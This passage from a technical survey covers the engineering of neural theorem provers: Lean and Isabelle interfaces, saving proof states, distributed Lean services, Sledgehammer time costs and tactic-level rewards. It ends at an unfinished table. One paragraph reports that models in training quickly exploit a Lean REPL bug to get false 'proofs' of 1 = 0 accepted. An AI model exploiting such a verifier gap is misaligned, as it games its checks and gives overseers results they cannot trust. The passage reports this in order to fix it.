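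After choosing a tactic, Aristotle works on the hardest of the resulting goals first, because this can reduce the average number of calls. Suppose that proving a goal or giving up on it takes 100 calls, and that the chances of success are again 90% for the easy goal and 30% for the hard one. Starting with the easy goal takes 190 calls on average, since nine times out of ten the program must then try the hard goal too. Starting with the hard goal takes 130 on average, since the tactic usually fails before the program makes any calls on the easy goal. Aristotle can also use part of its search budget to try to prove the negation of a goal, which rules out the whole branch if it succeeds.

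Some goals depend on each other and can't go into separate branches. *Pantograph* (Aniva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity. This leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?z and ?z ≤ 5, where ?z is a metavariable, a placeholder for a number not yet fixed. A branch that works only on the first goal might set ?z to 7, which proves 2 ≤ 7 but turns the other goal into 7 ≤ 5, which is false. Two independent branches could also set ?z to different numbers, and their proofs then couldn't be combined.

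NanoProof and Aristotle keep goals that share a metavariable together in one state. Pantograph reports which goals share one and leaves the search program to handle them. In the example, the program can first set the metavariable to 3, after which 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5 are independent goals.

### From HyperTree Proof Search to AlphaProof

Kripner and Straka trace neural AND-OR search to Holophrasm, a 2016 prover for the formal language Metamath. HyperTree Proof Search, which Lample and colleagues published in 2022, searched for proofs in Metamath and Lean 3, using language models to propose tactics and to judge which goals to work on. A hypertree is a tree in which one edge can lead to several nodes, just as one tactic can lead to several goals. Training the system took 1,260 days of A100 GPU time.

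Few other groups could build on the system because its Lean interface connected directly to the C++ internals of Lean 3, which the community has since abandoned. The published code also doesn't run as it stands, because Meta removed the references to its internal systems.

AlphaProof applied the same general approach on a much larger scale. The table compares its settings with NanoProof's. AlphaProof's settings come from the supplement to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. "Test-time training" is the phase in which AlphaProof trains further to solve one hard problem.

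| Setting | AlphaProof, main training | AlphaProof, test-time training | NanoProof, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | 3 billion | 3 billion | 1 billion |
| Tactics sampled per state | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Simulations at the start | 250 | 125 | 64 |
| Factor after each failure | 1.17 | 2 | – |
| Maximum simulations | 16,000 | – | – |

In AlphaProof's main training, each failed attempt to prove a theorem raises that theorem's simulation budget by 17%, so the budget reaches its cap of 16,000 after 27 failures. In test-time training, the budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure, so it reaches 16,000 after seven.

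With these settings, a first attempt makes roughly 1,500 calls to Lean and an attempt at the cap makes roughly 96,000, assuming that every simulation expands one new state and Lean runs all six tactics. The true numbers may differ because AlphaProof can return to a state and sample more tactics there, and some of the samples are duplicates.

Shen and Shi (2026), in *Keep the Proof State Live*, measured an average of about 45 milliseconds of processor time per tactic on fairly easy competition problems. At that rate, 1,500 calls take about a minute on one core and 96,000 take 72 minutes. Slow tactics would raise the total. For example, `aesop` runs a small proof search of its own and sometimes took several seconds in their tests.

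### Saving and restoring a proof state

While a search stays inside one process, branching is simple, because any number of tactics can start from the same numbered state in the Lean REPL. To continue a branch in a different process, the client has to save the state to a file first. For the example with x² = 9, the commands look like this:

```json
{"tactic": "rcases h with hpos | hneg", "proofState": 0}

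{"pickleTo": "split.olean", "proofState": 1}

{"unpickleProofStateFrom": "split.olean"}
```

The first command runs the tactic and returns state 1, with two open goals. The second saves that state to a file. The third loads the file in a different REPL, possibly on another machine, and returns a new number for the state. The file contains only what has changed since the imports, so the other machine needs the same libraries.

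The file is small, but loading it can be slow. Patel (2025), in *Lean Repl Cryogenics*, compared the REPL's method with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves a whole running process to disk. The initial Mathlib import took about 3.2 seconds.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment file from the REPL | 0.001 s | 2.4 s | 1.5 KB |
| Frozen process (CRIU) | 0.83 s | 0.51 s | 455 MB |

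Patel saved an environment containing only the imports, so a state from the middle of a long proof would need a larger file. The 2.4-second restore time is surprising because the test restored the file in the same process that had just imported Mathlib. The REPL apparently loaded the library again. That is too slow to repeat at every step of a search whose tactics take about 50 milliseconds, so a distributed search needs a way to load states on top of a library already in memory. Frozen processes restore faster, but a thousand of them would take up 455 gigabytes.

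Shen and Shi modified Lean's language server so that several branches can start from one proof state inside the same process, without using files. The environment, which takes up 2 to 4 gigabytes with Mathlib, never changes during a tactic, so all the branches share it. Each branch copies only the record of open goals and assignments, typically a few kilobytes. Running seven tactics on a simple arithmetic theorem took 0.58 seconds in parallel and 1.43 seconds one after another.

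Shen and Shi's main result is an average speedup of 14 times, but their baseline is unusually slow. It rebuilds the whole file for every branch, on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory that could run only about two builds at once. On one problem with 35 branches, the baseline took 2,641 seconds and the new method took 133. Shen and Shi estimate that a system with the library already loaded would need about 330 seconds, which reduces the advantage from 20 times to 2.5. Even that estimate assumes that every branch elaborates the theorem again, which the ordinary REPL's numbered states already make unnecessary. The new method's contribution is parallel branching without a separate copy of everything in memory, and the comparison of 0.58 seconds with 1.43 is a better measure of its value.

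### What Pantograph and LeanDojo support

LeanDojo, an earlier Python interface to Lean, starts from a theorem in an existing project. It replaces the human-written proof with a special `repl` tactic, so the search begins in the same context the human author had (*Source code for lean_dojo.interaction.dojo*). LeanDojo can save and resume proof states, but it applies each tactic to the whole list of open goals, so it can't search independent goals in parallel.

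Pantograph lets the search program choose which goal to work on. In automatic mode, the default, the other goals carry over into the next state, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. In manual mode, the other goals become dormant until the program restores them with `goal.continue`. Manual mode is more work, but it suits an AND-OR search, where each goal has its own node. Pantograph can also run the first line of a multi-line tactic such as `calc`, which chains equations together, and return the remaining goal. Aniva and colleagues report that LeanDojo accepts `calc` only as a complete block and does not support `have`, the tactic that introduces an intermediate claim.

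Pantograph can also write goal states to files, a feature its developer, Leni Aniva, called experimental in December 2024. In the discussion of that release, opened by RexWang (2024), *Pantograph*, the Lean contributor Eric Wieser warned that these files omit the state of environment extensions, where tactics keep some of their working data. As he remembered it, `simp` stores generated lemmas there, so a restored state may not behave like the original. Pantograph used the same saving mechanism as the Lean REPL, which had a related fault. The REPL crashed when Ahuja (2025) restored an environment that used Mathlib's tactics and then tried to use `linarith` in a proof. Its documentation also lists certain locally defined notations that it does not restore correctly.

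When two machines have each finished one branch of a proof, Pantograph can't merge the results into one proof state. Aniva (2025) described merging as a hard algorithmic problem. A search program can avoid merging by recording the tactics as text and assembling an ordinary proof file at the end. The program should check such a file anyway, because tools that work with live proof states have accepted false proofs before.

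### Proofs that pass in the search but fail in Lean

Until April 2025, the Lean REPL never sent proofs from its tactic mode to the kernel. In a thread on the problem, Kripner and Morrison (2025) discuss several "proofs" of 1 = 0 that the REPL accepted, including one that cites the theorem it is supposed to prove. Models in training find such gaps quickly. NanoProof found 12 incorrect proofs in the validation half of the miniF2F benchmark that the REPL had marked as correct.

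The REPL's developers fixed this by checking the entire proof term after every tactic. Kripner and Straka found two drawbacks. First, the fix repeats work. If each tactic adds about the same amount to the term, checking a proof of *n* tactics takes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units of work. A 30-step proof needs 465 units, compared with 30 if the REPL checked each part once. Second, the fix rejects some correct proofs. After a tactic like `have`, the REPL treats the new claim and the rest of the proof as separate branches. In each branch, the other still appears as a hole in the proof, so the check of the whole term always fails.

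LeanTree, the interface that NanoProof uses, checks only the piece that the latest tactic added. The total work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and finished branches no longer fail because of other branches. Kripner and Straka still export every finished proof as a standalone file and check it in Lean itself, but this adds only one call per success to a search that has already made thousands.

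Poiroux suggests skipping tactic mode and relying on the automatic reuse in his experimental REPL. The client sends the theorem with one tactic, then with two, and so on, and the REPL elaborates only the new tactic each time. The total work again grows linearly with the number of tactics. Since each request is an ordinary Lean command, this also avoids the bugs of tactic mode.

### How Harmonic moved proof states between machines

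Harmonic's Aristotle produced formal proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its search needed many more CPU cores than the company's GPU machines had, so Harmonic's engineers built a separate service for Lean calls. To save money, they wanted to run it on preemptible machines, which Google can take back at short notice. Such machines are awkward for a search over live proof states, because the states in a machine's memory are lost when Google takes it back.

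The first version was a Python library that managed a pool of REPLs on one machine and saved proof states to the local disk. To use more machines, Harmonic put the REPLs behind a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming connections. Each saved state stayed on the machine that produced it, and the client received a reference containing the names of the machine and the file.

This tied every connection to one machine. The load balancer could only assign whole connections, and nobody could predict how much work each would bring, so some machines were overloaded and others underused. A client that lost its connection had to reconnect to the same machine, which the load balancer could not guarantee. Whenever the service shrank, it cut off some clients in the middle of their work. Connections also dropped for reasons the engineers never fully identified.

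In the next version, each request carried its own proof state. The engineers could compress states to about 8% of their original size, small enough for the service to return one with each result and for the client to send it back with the next request. Any machine could then run any tactic. Harmonic calls this design "semantically stateless". The service still works on proof states, but no machine has to store them between requests. Shen and Shi write that Harmonic's machines rebuild the full proof state for every request, but Harmonic says they decompress and import a saved state.

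The new version used gRPC, a standard protocol whose requests Google's load balancer can route one by one. But gRPC limited the total number of requests over the lifetime of a connection, so busy clients had to keep reconnecting. The load balancer also had no common queue, so it couldn't share capacity fairly between clients, and the engineers couldn't see how many requests were waiting or how many machines they needed.

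For the third version, Harmonic wrote its own protocol and a router in C++. The router sends each request to a machine with an idle core. If no core is idle, the request waits in a global queue for the next free one. Results can return in any order, so a slow tactic doesn't hold up fast ones from the same client.

The machines open the connections to the router. When a machine disappears, its connection breaks, and the router sends its unfinished requests to other machines. This works because each request includes everything needed to run it. In theory, one router with eight cores can manage about 200,000 processors, although Harmonic runs several smaller clusters in different regions.

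### The rule for adding machines

The global queue also told Harmonic when to add machines. Once a minute, a script reads the number of waiting requests *L*, the number *R* that the service completed in the past minute, and the average number of machines *B*. If *L* is at least *R*, the backlog amounts to a minute of work or more, and the script sets the minimum number of machines to

(*R* + *L*/*C*) / (*R*/*B*),

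where *C* is the target time for clearing the queue, normally five minutes. The numerator is the number of requests to process per minute. The denominator is how many one machine can process.

Suppose that 100 machines completed 60,000 requests in the past minute, so each handles 600 a minute, and 600,000 requests are waiting. To keep up with new requests and clear the queue in five minutes, the service has to process 60,000 + 600,000/5 = 180,000 a minute, which takes 300 machines. If the queue contains less than a minute of work, the script lowers the minimum number of machines to one, and Google's usual rule sets the number based on how busy the processors are.

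The formula assumes that requests arrive as fast as the service completed them in the past minute, but in a sudden surge they arrive faster. If 150,000 requests arrived each minute in the example, 300 machines would reduce the queue by only 30,000 a minute and take 20 minutes to clear it. The script runs every minute, so it would request more machines as long as the backlog stayed large.

With this rule, growing from 1 to 100 units of capacity took 10 minutes instead of 2 hours. At its olympiad peak of nearly 500,000 processors, the service used 95 to 100% of their capacity, so the router kept them supplied with work. That figure includes time spent unpacking and importing states, so it doesn't measure proof search alone.

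Harmonic has considered storing states at the router and sending each request, preferably, to a machine that already has the state it needs. If that machine was busy, the request could go to another. This would save some of the transfer and import time without returning to fixed connections.

### What the live states cost

Fixed overhead matters more when calls are short. If sending a request, restoring its state and returning the result takes 50 milliseconds in total, this adds about 1% to a five-second check of a whole proof but doubles the time of a 50-millisecond tactic. One remedy is to do more in each call. In Aristotle, an action can be a sequence of several tactics, and the model may reason at length before writing an action.

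Sending states with the requests also takes bandwidth. Suppose a 1-megabyte state compresses to 80 kilobytes. If 100,000 processors each receive one such request per second, the network has to carry 8 gigabytes per second, not counting the results. Harmonic mentions the cost of transfers between regions and the memory that clients need to hold all the states of a long search.

Keeping states inside the REPL moves the memory problem to the checker. In mid-2025 the Lean REPL still stored every proof state until the process ended, including those from abandoned branches. In a discussion between Poiroux and Shan (2025), Jiaming Shan proposed a command for removing stored states. Pantograph already lets the client delete old goal states and reclaim their memory.

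Losing a process with thousands of live states can also waste a lot of computation, because the search has to rerun its tactics to recover every state it hasn't saved elsewhere. Pantograph's *Introduction* explains that a long-running tactic must itself check whether it has been cancelled. If a tactic hangs without checking, Pantograph's built-in time limit has no effect, and the only remedy is to kill the process.

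Finally, each search alternates between the model and Lean. Suppose the model takes 0.4 seconds to propose six tactics and six Lean workers take 0.1 seconds to run them. A single search would then leave the GPU idle for a fifth of the time and the Lean workers idle for four fifths. At half a second per simulation, AlphaProof's starting budget of 250 simulations would take about two minutes, and its maximum of 16,000 would take more than two hours.

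Running many searches at once fills the idle time. NanoProof's training system has a pool of GPUs and a pool of Lean workers, and each pool serves whichever search needs it next. This raises throughput, but it doesn't make any single search finish sooner. A single search can be sped up by expanding several states at the same time, but it then has to choose some of them before the results from the others are back.

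## Isabelle: saved sessions, parallel checking and the price of Sledgehammer

A new Lean process spends its first seconds loading Mathlib and building lookup tables. Isabelle skips most of that work. It groups theory files into sessions, and after checking a session once, it can write the complete state to disk as a heap image. Later processes start from that image. Lean has an experimental option that similarly saves its state just after the imports.

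*Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) reports timings for this on a machine with 32 logical processors. The software keeps a pool of warm Isabelle processes, much as Kimina Lean Server does for Lean. HOL is Isabelle's basic library, and HOL-Analysis covers mathematical analysis.

| Library | Building the image, once | Starting a process from it | Reusing a warm process | Memory per process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
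| HOL | comes with Isabelle | 2.3 s | 0.002 s | 0.9 GB |
| HOL-Library | 114 s | 3.4 s | 0.002 s | 1.1 GB |
| HOL-Analysis | 360 s | 6.0 s | 0.002 s | 1.3 GB |

Starting a fresh HOL-Analysis process takes six seconds, at least as long as a cold start in Lean, so warm processes matter just as much in Isabelle. In Ren and Li's tests, scripted proof attempts averaged 0.6 seconds each in a warm process. Starting a fresh process for every attempt would multiply the total work by 11 (1 + 6/0.6).

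Cold starts also get slower when many happen at once. With 32 workers, the median start took 156 seconds instead of 6, and the workers spent 64% of their time waiting for processes to start. Ren and Li ruled out a shortage of memory but did not find the cause. The slowdown may come from reading the images, because each process loads its own private copy and shares only about 13 megabytes with the others. A training run should probably start its workers in advance and keep them running.

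### Checking proofs in parallel

A later proof uses only the statement of an earlier theorem. Wenzel's *READ-EVAL-PRINT in Parallel and Asynchronous Proof-checking* (2013) explains that Isabelle can therefore hand a proof to another processor core and go on to the next theorem, as long as every proof has finished by the end. Isabelle can also check parts of a single proof in parallel, such as the two cases of a case split.

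A REPL hinders parallel checking because it has to report whether one command succeeded before it accepts the next. Isabelle's newer interfaces treat the proof text as a document. The client submits edits, and Isabelle determines which parts to recheck and in what order.

As in Lean, parallel checking helps only when some cores would otherwise be idle. On Ren and Li's machine, Isabelle's build tool checked the 166,438 commands of HOL-Analysis in six minutes. A single worker that received the library block by block checked about 1,600 commands a minute, so the whole library would take it about 104 minutes. Parallelism explains only part of this gap, because each call to the worker also had a fixed delay. A call with one command took 0.34 seconds on average, partly because the service polls for results only every 0.1 seconds. That is slow for a step-level search, since the Lean tactics that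 Shen and Shi measured needed about 45 milliseconds of processor time.

With 32 workers, the rate rose to 44,900 commands a minute, compared with 27,700 for the build tool. The build tool had to wait for each theory's imports, but the workers could take theories in any order because the heap image already contained those imports.

### PISA and later interfaces

The most common interface for training is still PISA, which dates from 2021. According to its project page, *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, it offers REPL-like access to running Isabelle sessions and builds on the scala-isabelle library. The main interfaces differ in what one call can run and how a search returns to an earlier state.

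| Interface | What one call runs | How a search goes back |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | one command | resumes a state saved under a name in the same process |
| Isabelle server | whole theory files | cannot return to a point inside a proof |
| REPL of He and colleagues | one proof step | clones or restores a state |
| Isabelle Pool Server | one command, a block or a whole file | removes the text added since a checkpoint |

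PISA runs one Isabelle process per worker. Ren and Li report that PISA's instructions give each server its own copy of Isabelle and the heap images to avoid disk errors. Each copy takes 35 gigabytes if it includes the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of Isabelle proofs.

The Isabelle server has been part of the standard distribution since 2018. It can manage several sessions at once, but it has no command for running a single step or reading a goal, so it suits only whole-proof generation.

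In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people in the Isabelle community and researchers who had moved to Lean what was holding back machine learning on Isabelle. One of the two main complaints was the lack of a REPL that could serve many clients at once, so they built one that works across a cluster.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another REPL, written for work on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked correctness proof. In one part of that project, a single proof step took more than a minute to process. The REPL caches results so that Isabelle doesn't rerun unrelated theorems and proofs.

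In Isabelle Pool Server, a checkpoint records a version of the document. Restoring it deletes whatever came later, and Isabelle keeps its results for the remaining text. Ren and Li tested this on 200 proof states. Saving took 3 milliseconds and restoring took 20 on average, including the extra delay in the next call. Replaying the theory up to the same state took a median of 8 seconds near the start of a file and 91 seconds near the end. But replay is a weak baseline, since PISA can also save states, and Ren and Li did not time PISA's method. Their checkpoints are also tied to one process, so they don't solve Harmonic's problem of moving Lean states between machines.

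The server enforces a time limit on every call, and in the tests every looping step stopped at its limit, but some of the memory stayed in use. A rewriting loop that ran for 120 seconds typically left 7 gigabytes in a process that normally needs 1.3, and undoing the step did not free the memory. The client has to close such a process and start another.

### What happens in a Sledgehammer call

Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer looks for a proof of the current goal with the help of outside programs. A call has four stages:

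1. Sledgehammer selects library facts that look relevant to the goal, usually hundreds of them.
2. It translates the goal and the facts into a simpler logical language and runs several automatic provers on them, such as E, Vampire and Z3.
3. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer extracts the list of facts that the proof used.
4. It tries several of Isabelle's own tactics with those facts and returns the one that proves the goal fastest.

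*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) reports that Sledgehammer originally kept only the list of facts because the provers' explanations are hard to interpret and often ambiguous. The output is a line such as `by (metis Rats_cases' less_irrefl)`, which Isabelle's kernel checks like any other step.

Sledgehammer can take tens of seconds to find the line, but rerunning the line is quick. In the last stage, each tactic gets one second by default, according to *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019). *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) reports that more specific facts made the average `metis` call 84 milliseconds, or 38%, faster, which implies a drop from about 220 milliseconds to about 140. A training system that saves the line can recheck the proof in a tiny fraction of the original search time.

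Failed Sledgehammer calls take the longest, because the provers run until the time limit. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) recounts an early test in which Böhme and Nipkow ran three provers on 1,240 goals, giving each prover two minutes per goal. Sledgehammer produced complete proofs for 48% of the goals. At those settings, a failure can use up to six minutes of processor time.

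### Thor and Draft, Sketch, and Prove

*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was one of two systems from that year that established the usual way of combining Sledgehammer with a language model. Its training data had a special marker in place of every step that Sledgehammer could do, so the model learned when to call it. During a search, the program called Sledgehammer whenever the model produced the marker. The model needed Sledgehammer because it was bad at choosing facts from the library. Without Sledgehammer, only 1.9% of the model's steps that cited such facts advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of its other steps.

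Thor allowed 10 seconds for each ordinary step and 30 seconds for each Sledgehammer call. The search for a proof ended after 300 queries to the model or 500 seconds, so at most 16 Sledgehammer calls could run to their limit. On 3,000 theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, the success rates were:

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone, 120 s | 25.7% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% |
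| Either of the two | 48.8% |
| Thor | 57.0% |

The last 8.2 percentage points come from using the model and Sledgehammer within one proof, where the model can reduce a goal to pieces that Sledgehammer can finish.

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* used Sledgehammer more heavily. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, started from an informal proof, by a person or a model, and had a second model turn it into an Isabelle outline with gaps. For each gap, the program tried 11 common tactics for up to 10 seconds each, and then Sledgehammer for up to 120. (Both papers say they use the default Sledgehammer limit of Isabelle2021, but one gives it as 30 seconds and the other as 120.)

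A gap that nothing could fill might therefore take 11 × 10 + 120 = 230 seconds. The system tried up to 100 outlines per problem, so if all 100 failed at their first gap after the full 230 seconds, checking one problem would take 6.4 hours. Most tactics fail much sooner, but the example shows why the faster tactics should run first.

Sledgehammer alone solved 10.4% of the problems in the test half of miniF2F. Adding the 11 tactics, which take little compute, doubled this to 20.9%. The full system, given informal proofs written by people, solved 39.3%. The rate fell to 30.3% when the model had to write complete proofs instead of leaving gaps for the automatic tools.

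### Isabelle provers since 2025

Newer systems have kept similar time limits but differ in when they call Sledgehammer. *ProofAug* (2025) copied the limits of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (10 seconds per step and 120 seconds per Sledgehammer call) and ran 12 PISA processes in parallel on one processor.

IsaMini calls Sledgehammer most often. In its simplified proof language, MiniLang, the model states the intermediate claims and an improved version of Sledgehammer has to prove each one. The model can suggest facts to use or avoid. Xu, Wang and colleagues allowed 500 seconds and 16 processor cores. Their better model proved 69.1% of the benchmark theorems in one attempt, but 35.5% without Sledgehammer. This comparison exaggerates the tool's importance because MiniLang assumes that it is available. In Isabelle's ordinary proof language, adding Sledgehammer raised the model's success rate from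 40.2% to 63.9%, still a larger gain than Thor's 18 points on a similar benchmark.

For the seL4 proofs, He and colleagues call Sledgehammer only after the tree search has failed, and only on the 16 best states. At 60 seconds per call, this takes at most 16 minutes. Each round of the search expands up to five states with 128 candidate steps each, so it can produce 640 new states. Running Sledgehammer on all of them one after another could take almost 11 hours.

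This system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It found 58% of its successful proofs within 10 minutes, but a few very slow ones raised the average to 139 minutes. That average is hard to reconcile with the stated limit of 120 minutes per theorem.

When a model is expensive to query, calling Sledgehammer early can make sense. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that tries Sledgehammer on a failed proof before asking the language model for another attempt. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that likewise leaves detailed reasoning to automatic provers. With GPT 6 Sol, the agent solved all of miniF2F at an average of $0.17 per problem. This figure covers only model fees, not the provers' processor time.

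Published timings of complete Isabelle training runs in which a model generates the attempts are hard to find. Ren and Li's timings come closest, but a script generated their attempts, and none called Sledgehammer. One worker checked 6,436 attempts an hour, and 32 workers checked 34,518. That is only 5.4 times as many, mainly because workers were slow to start and some finished early.

Their figure of 0.6 seconds per attempt still gives an idea of how much time Sledgehammer would add. With 32 warm workers, a GRPO batch of 1,024 such attempts would take about 19 seconds. If every attempt also made one 30-second Sledgehammer call, the batch would take more than 16 minutes. It could take even longer, because each call runs several provers that share the same cores. For this reason, Isabelle Pool Server limits how many Sledgehammer calls run at once.

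## Mixed designs: step-level information from whole-proof checks

A single check of a whole proof can return the position of each error and the goals before and after each tactic, so a system can get step-level information without a separate call for every tactic. If the first error in a 40-line proof is on line 30, a system that uses only the pass/fail result discards 29 lines that Lean accepted, along with the goal that was open when the proof went wrong. Several systems use this information to continue a search or to train a model, and they differ in how much extra checking they need.

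### Truncate and resume

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, built a tree search out of whole-proof checks. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete proof, and Lean checks it.
2. If there is an error, the search program cuts the text at the first one and discards the rest.
3. The program splits the accepted text into tactics and adds the state after each tactic to a tree.
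4. It picks a state from the tree, not necessarily the newest, and gives the model the proof up to that point with the state written out as a comment.
5. The model writes the rest of the proof, and Lean checks the old and new text together.

Suppose the model attempts the theorem from the first section and writes this:

```lean
  rcases h with hpos | hneg
  · norm_num [hpos]
  · linarith
```

The last line fails because `linarith` handles only linear arithmetic and the goal contains x². The program keeps the first two lines and adds the open goal:

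```lean
  rcases h with hpos | hneg
  · norm_num [hpos]
  /- tactic state:
  case inr
  x : ℤ
  hneg : x = -3
  ⊢ x ^ 2 = 9 -/
```

The model now has to write only `· norm_num [hneg]`. Lean runs six tactics in two calls, because the second call reruns the two lines that Lean had already accepted. A step-level search trying the same tactics would run each one once, for a total of four tactics in four calls.

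The repetition grows with the number of rounds. If a 30-tactic proof takes five rounds of six tactics each, Lean runs 6 + 12 + 18 + 24 + 30 = 90 tactics, plus the ones that fail. At the 45 milliseconds per tactic that Shen and Shi measured, the 60 repeated tactics take less than three seconds. Loading Mathlib probably took longer, because Xin, Ren and colleagues started a new process for every check.

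They compared this search with independent whole-proof attempts on the test half of miniF2F. Every attempt takes one model completion and one Lean call, so the columns compare equal numbers of checks.

| Method | 3,200 attempts | 25,600 attempts | 102,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent whole proofs | 54.9% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Truncate and resume, no state comment | – | 58.4% | 61.1% |
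| Truncate and resume | 55.0% | 59.6% | 62.7% |

The search makes no difference with 3,200 attempts, but with 102,400 it solves six more of the 244 problems, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. Most of that gain disappears without the state comment. Obtaining the state adds almost no computation because it comes from a check that the program has to run anyway. However, the model needed special training to use it, in which it learned to predict the state comments as well as the tactics.

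### Credit for individual tactics in training

Ordinary GRPO gives every token of a rejected proof the same negative score, including the tokens of tactics that worked. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use the error positions to score each tactic separately:

- Every tactic in an accepted proof gets 1.
- In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05.
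- The tactic with the first error gets −0.1, and so does everything after it.

The later tactics count as errors because the model based them on an invalid step. The training program subtracts the group's mean pass/fail reward from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO score, but only on the tactic's first token. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `rcases`, so it determines the method the model tries next.

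Kim and Yun sampled four attempts per theorem. If Lean accepts one of them, the mean reward is 0.25 and the scores are:

| First token of a tactic | Usual GRPO score | Tactic score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a rejected proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

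Training therefore still discourages a sound tactic in a failed proof almost as strongly as a failing tactic. The tactic scores matter more when all four attempts fail. Every attempt then has the same reward, so plain GRPO provides no training signal, but the tactic scores of −0.05 and −0.1 still provide one.

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 trained further on STP's data. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The columns show the share of problems solved within 32 or 64 attempts.

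| Model and training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP, no further training | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| STP, pass/fail reward | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| STP, pass/fail and tactic rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek, no further training | 54.9% | 57.2% | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek, pass/fail reward | 55.3% | 57.4% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
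| DeepSeek, pass/fail and tactic rewards | 56.3% | 57.8% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The tactic rewards add between 0 and 1.4 points to the results of pass/fail training. The gains are small, since 1.4 points on miniF2F is three or four problems and some results have a standard deviation of nearly a point. But the tactic rewards did not lower the result in any of the eight comparisons.

It's less clear that the gains come from knowing where a proof failed. In one control, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, using only Lean's verdict. STP then solved 57.7% and 58.7% of miniF2F, about the same as with the full method, but its ProofNet results fell to 17.6% and 18.1%. In another control, they spread each tactic's score over all its tokens, and the miniF2F results dropped to 56.3% and 57.8%. On miniF2F, the extra weight on the first token may matter more than the location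 of the error.

This design needs no additional Lean calls, but Lean has to return a record of the tactics along with its verdict. Kim and Yun report that sorting and scoring the tactics takes negligible time. They limited each check to 15 seconds after trying shorter and longer limits.

More detailed rewards do not always help. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a bonus for tactics that reduce the number of open goals and another based on how much automation each tactic provides. Both did slightly worse than a plain pass/fail reward. Counting goals is a crude measure of progress. In the example above, `rcases` is the right first step, but it raises the number of goals from one to two. The bonuses applied only to accepted proofs, so this experiment did not test whether a model can learn from the sound parts of failed proofs.

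### Several continuations in one file

After truncating a proof, a search may want to try several endings. Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, check them all in one call by writing each ending as a separate theorem in the same file:

```lean
import Mathlib

private theorem p0 (x : ℤ) (h : x = 3 ∨ x = -3) : x ^ 2 = 9 := by
  rcases h with hpos | hneg
  · norm_num [hpos]
  · linarith

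private theorem p1 (x : ℤ) (h : x = 3 ∨ x = -3) : x ^ 2 = 9 := by
  rcases h with hpos | hneg
  · norm_num [hpos]
  · norm_num [hneg]
```

Each error message has a line number, so the program can match it to a candidate and to a step within that candidate. An error in `p0` does not affect `p1`. One call therefore returns a separate verdict, error position and open goal for every candidate.

The main saving is that Lean imports Mathlib once per file instead of once per candidate. In the layout Acharya and colleagues describe, every copy contains the statement and the accepted beginning of the proof, so Lean has to process both again for each candidate. They nevertheless count processing the shared statement as work done only once.

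On 20 miniF2F theorems, one call with 6 candidates was 5.9 times faster than six separate calls, and one call with 16 candidates was 15.3 times faster than sixteen. If loading takes *c* seconds and each candidate takes *e*, checking *K* candidates in one file is faster than using *K* fresh processes by a factor of

*K*(*c* + *e*) / (*c* + *Ke*).

Both measurements fit this formula if *e* is about 0.3% of *c*, so nearly all the time went into loading. Lean may also have processed several of the theorems in parallel, which would make *e* look smaller than it is. The gain shrinks for slower proofs. With the 4 seconds of loading and 3.8 seconds of checking from the AXLE benchmark, checking six candidates in one file would be only 1.7 times faster than checking them separately. Warm processes already avoid the repeated import, so batching is mainly useful to someone who doesn't want to run a pool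 of them.

A very slow candidate delays the whole batch. Each call has a limit of 90 seconds, so if one of six candidates runs forever, the call times out before all six are checked. To avoid losing the good candidates, the program splits the batch and checks the parts again, but the part containing the slow candidate also times out. If the program halves the batch each time, isolating the slow candidate takes three or four timeouts, which is up to six of the ten minutes allowed per theorem. With separate warm workers, the slow candidate would occupy one worker for 90 seconds while the others finished.

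VERITAS uses general-purpose models without further training. It first samples five whole proofs. If they all fail, it searches from the opening steps that the proof assistant accepted, with up to ten rounds of six candidates each. The table compares it with two other methods that continue from the same five failed attempts. Acharya and colleagues reimplemented both, one in the style of COPRA, which proposes one tactic at a time, and one in the style of Reflexion, which writes new whole proofs after reflecting on the errors. Fees are the total cost of the models during the search across all 244 test problems.

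| Method | Solved, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Lean calls per theorem | Fees | Solved, GPT-6 Luna | Lean calls per theorem | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
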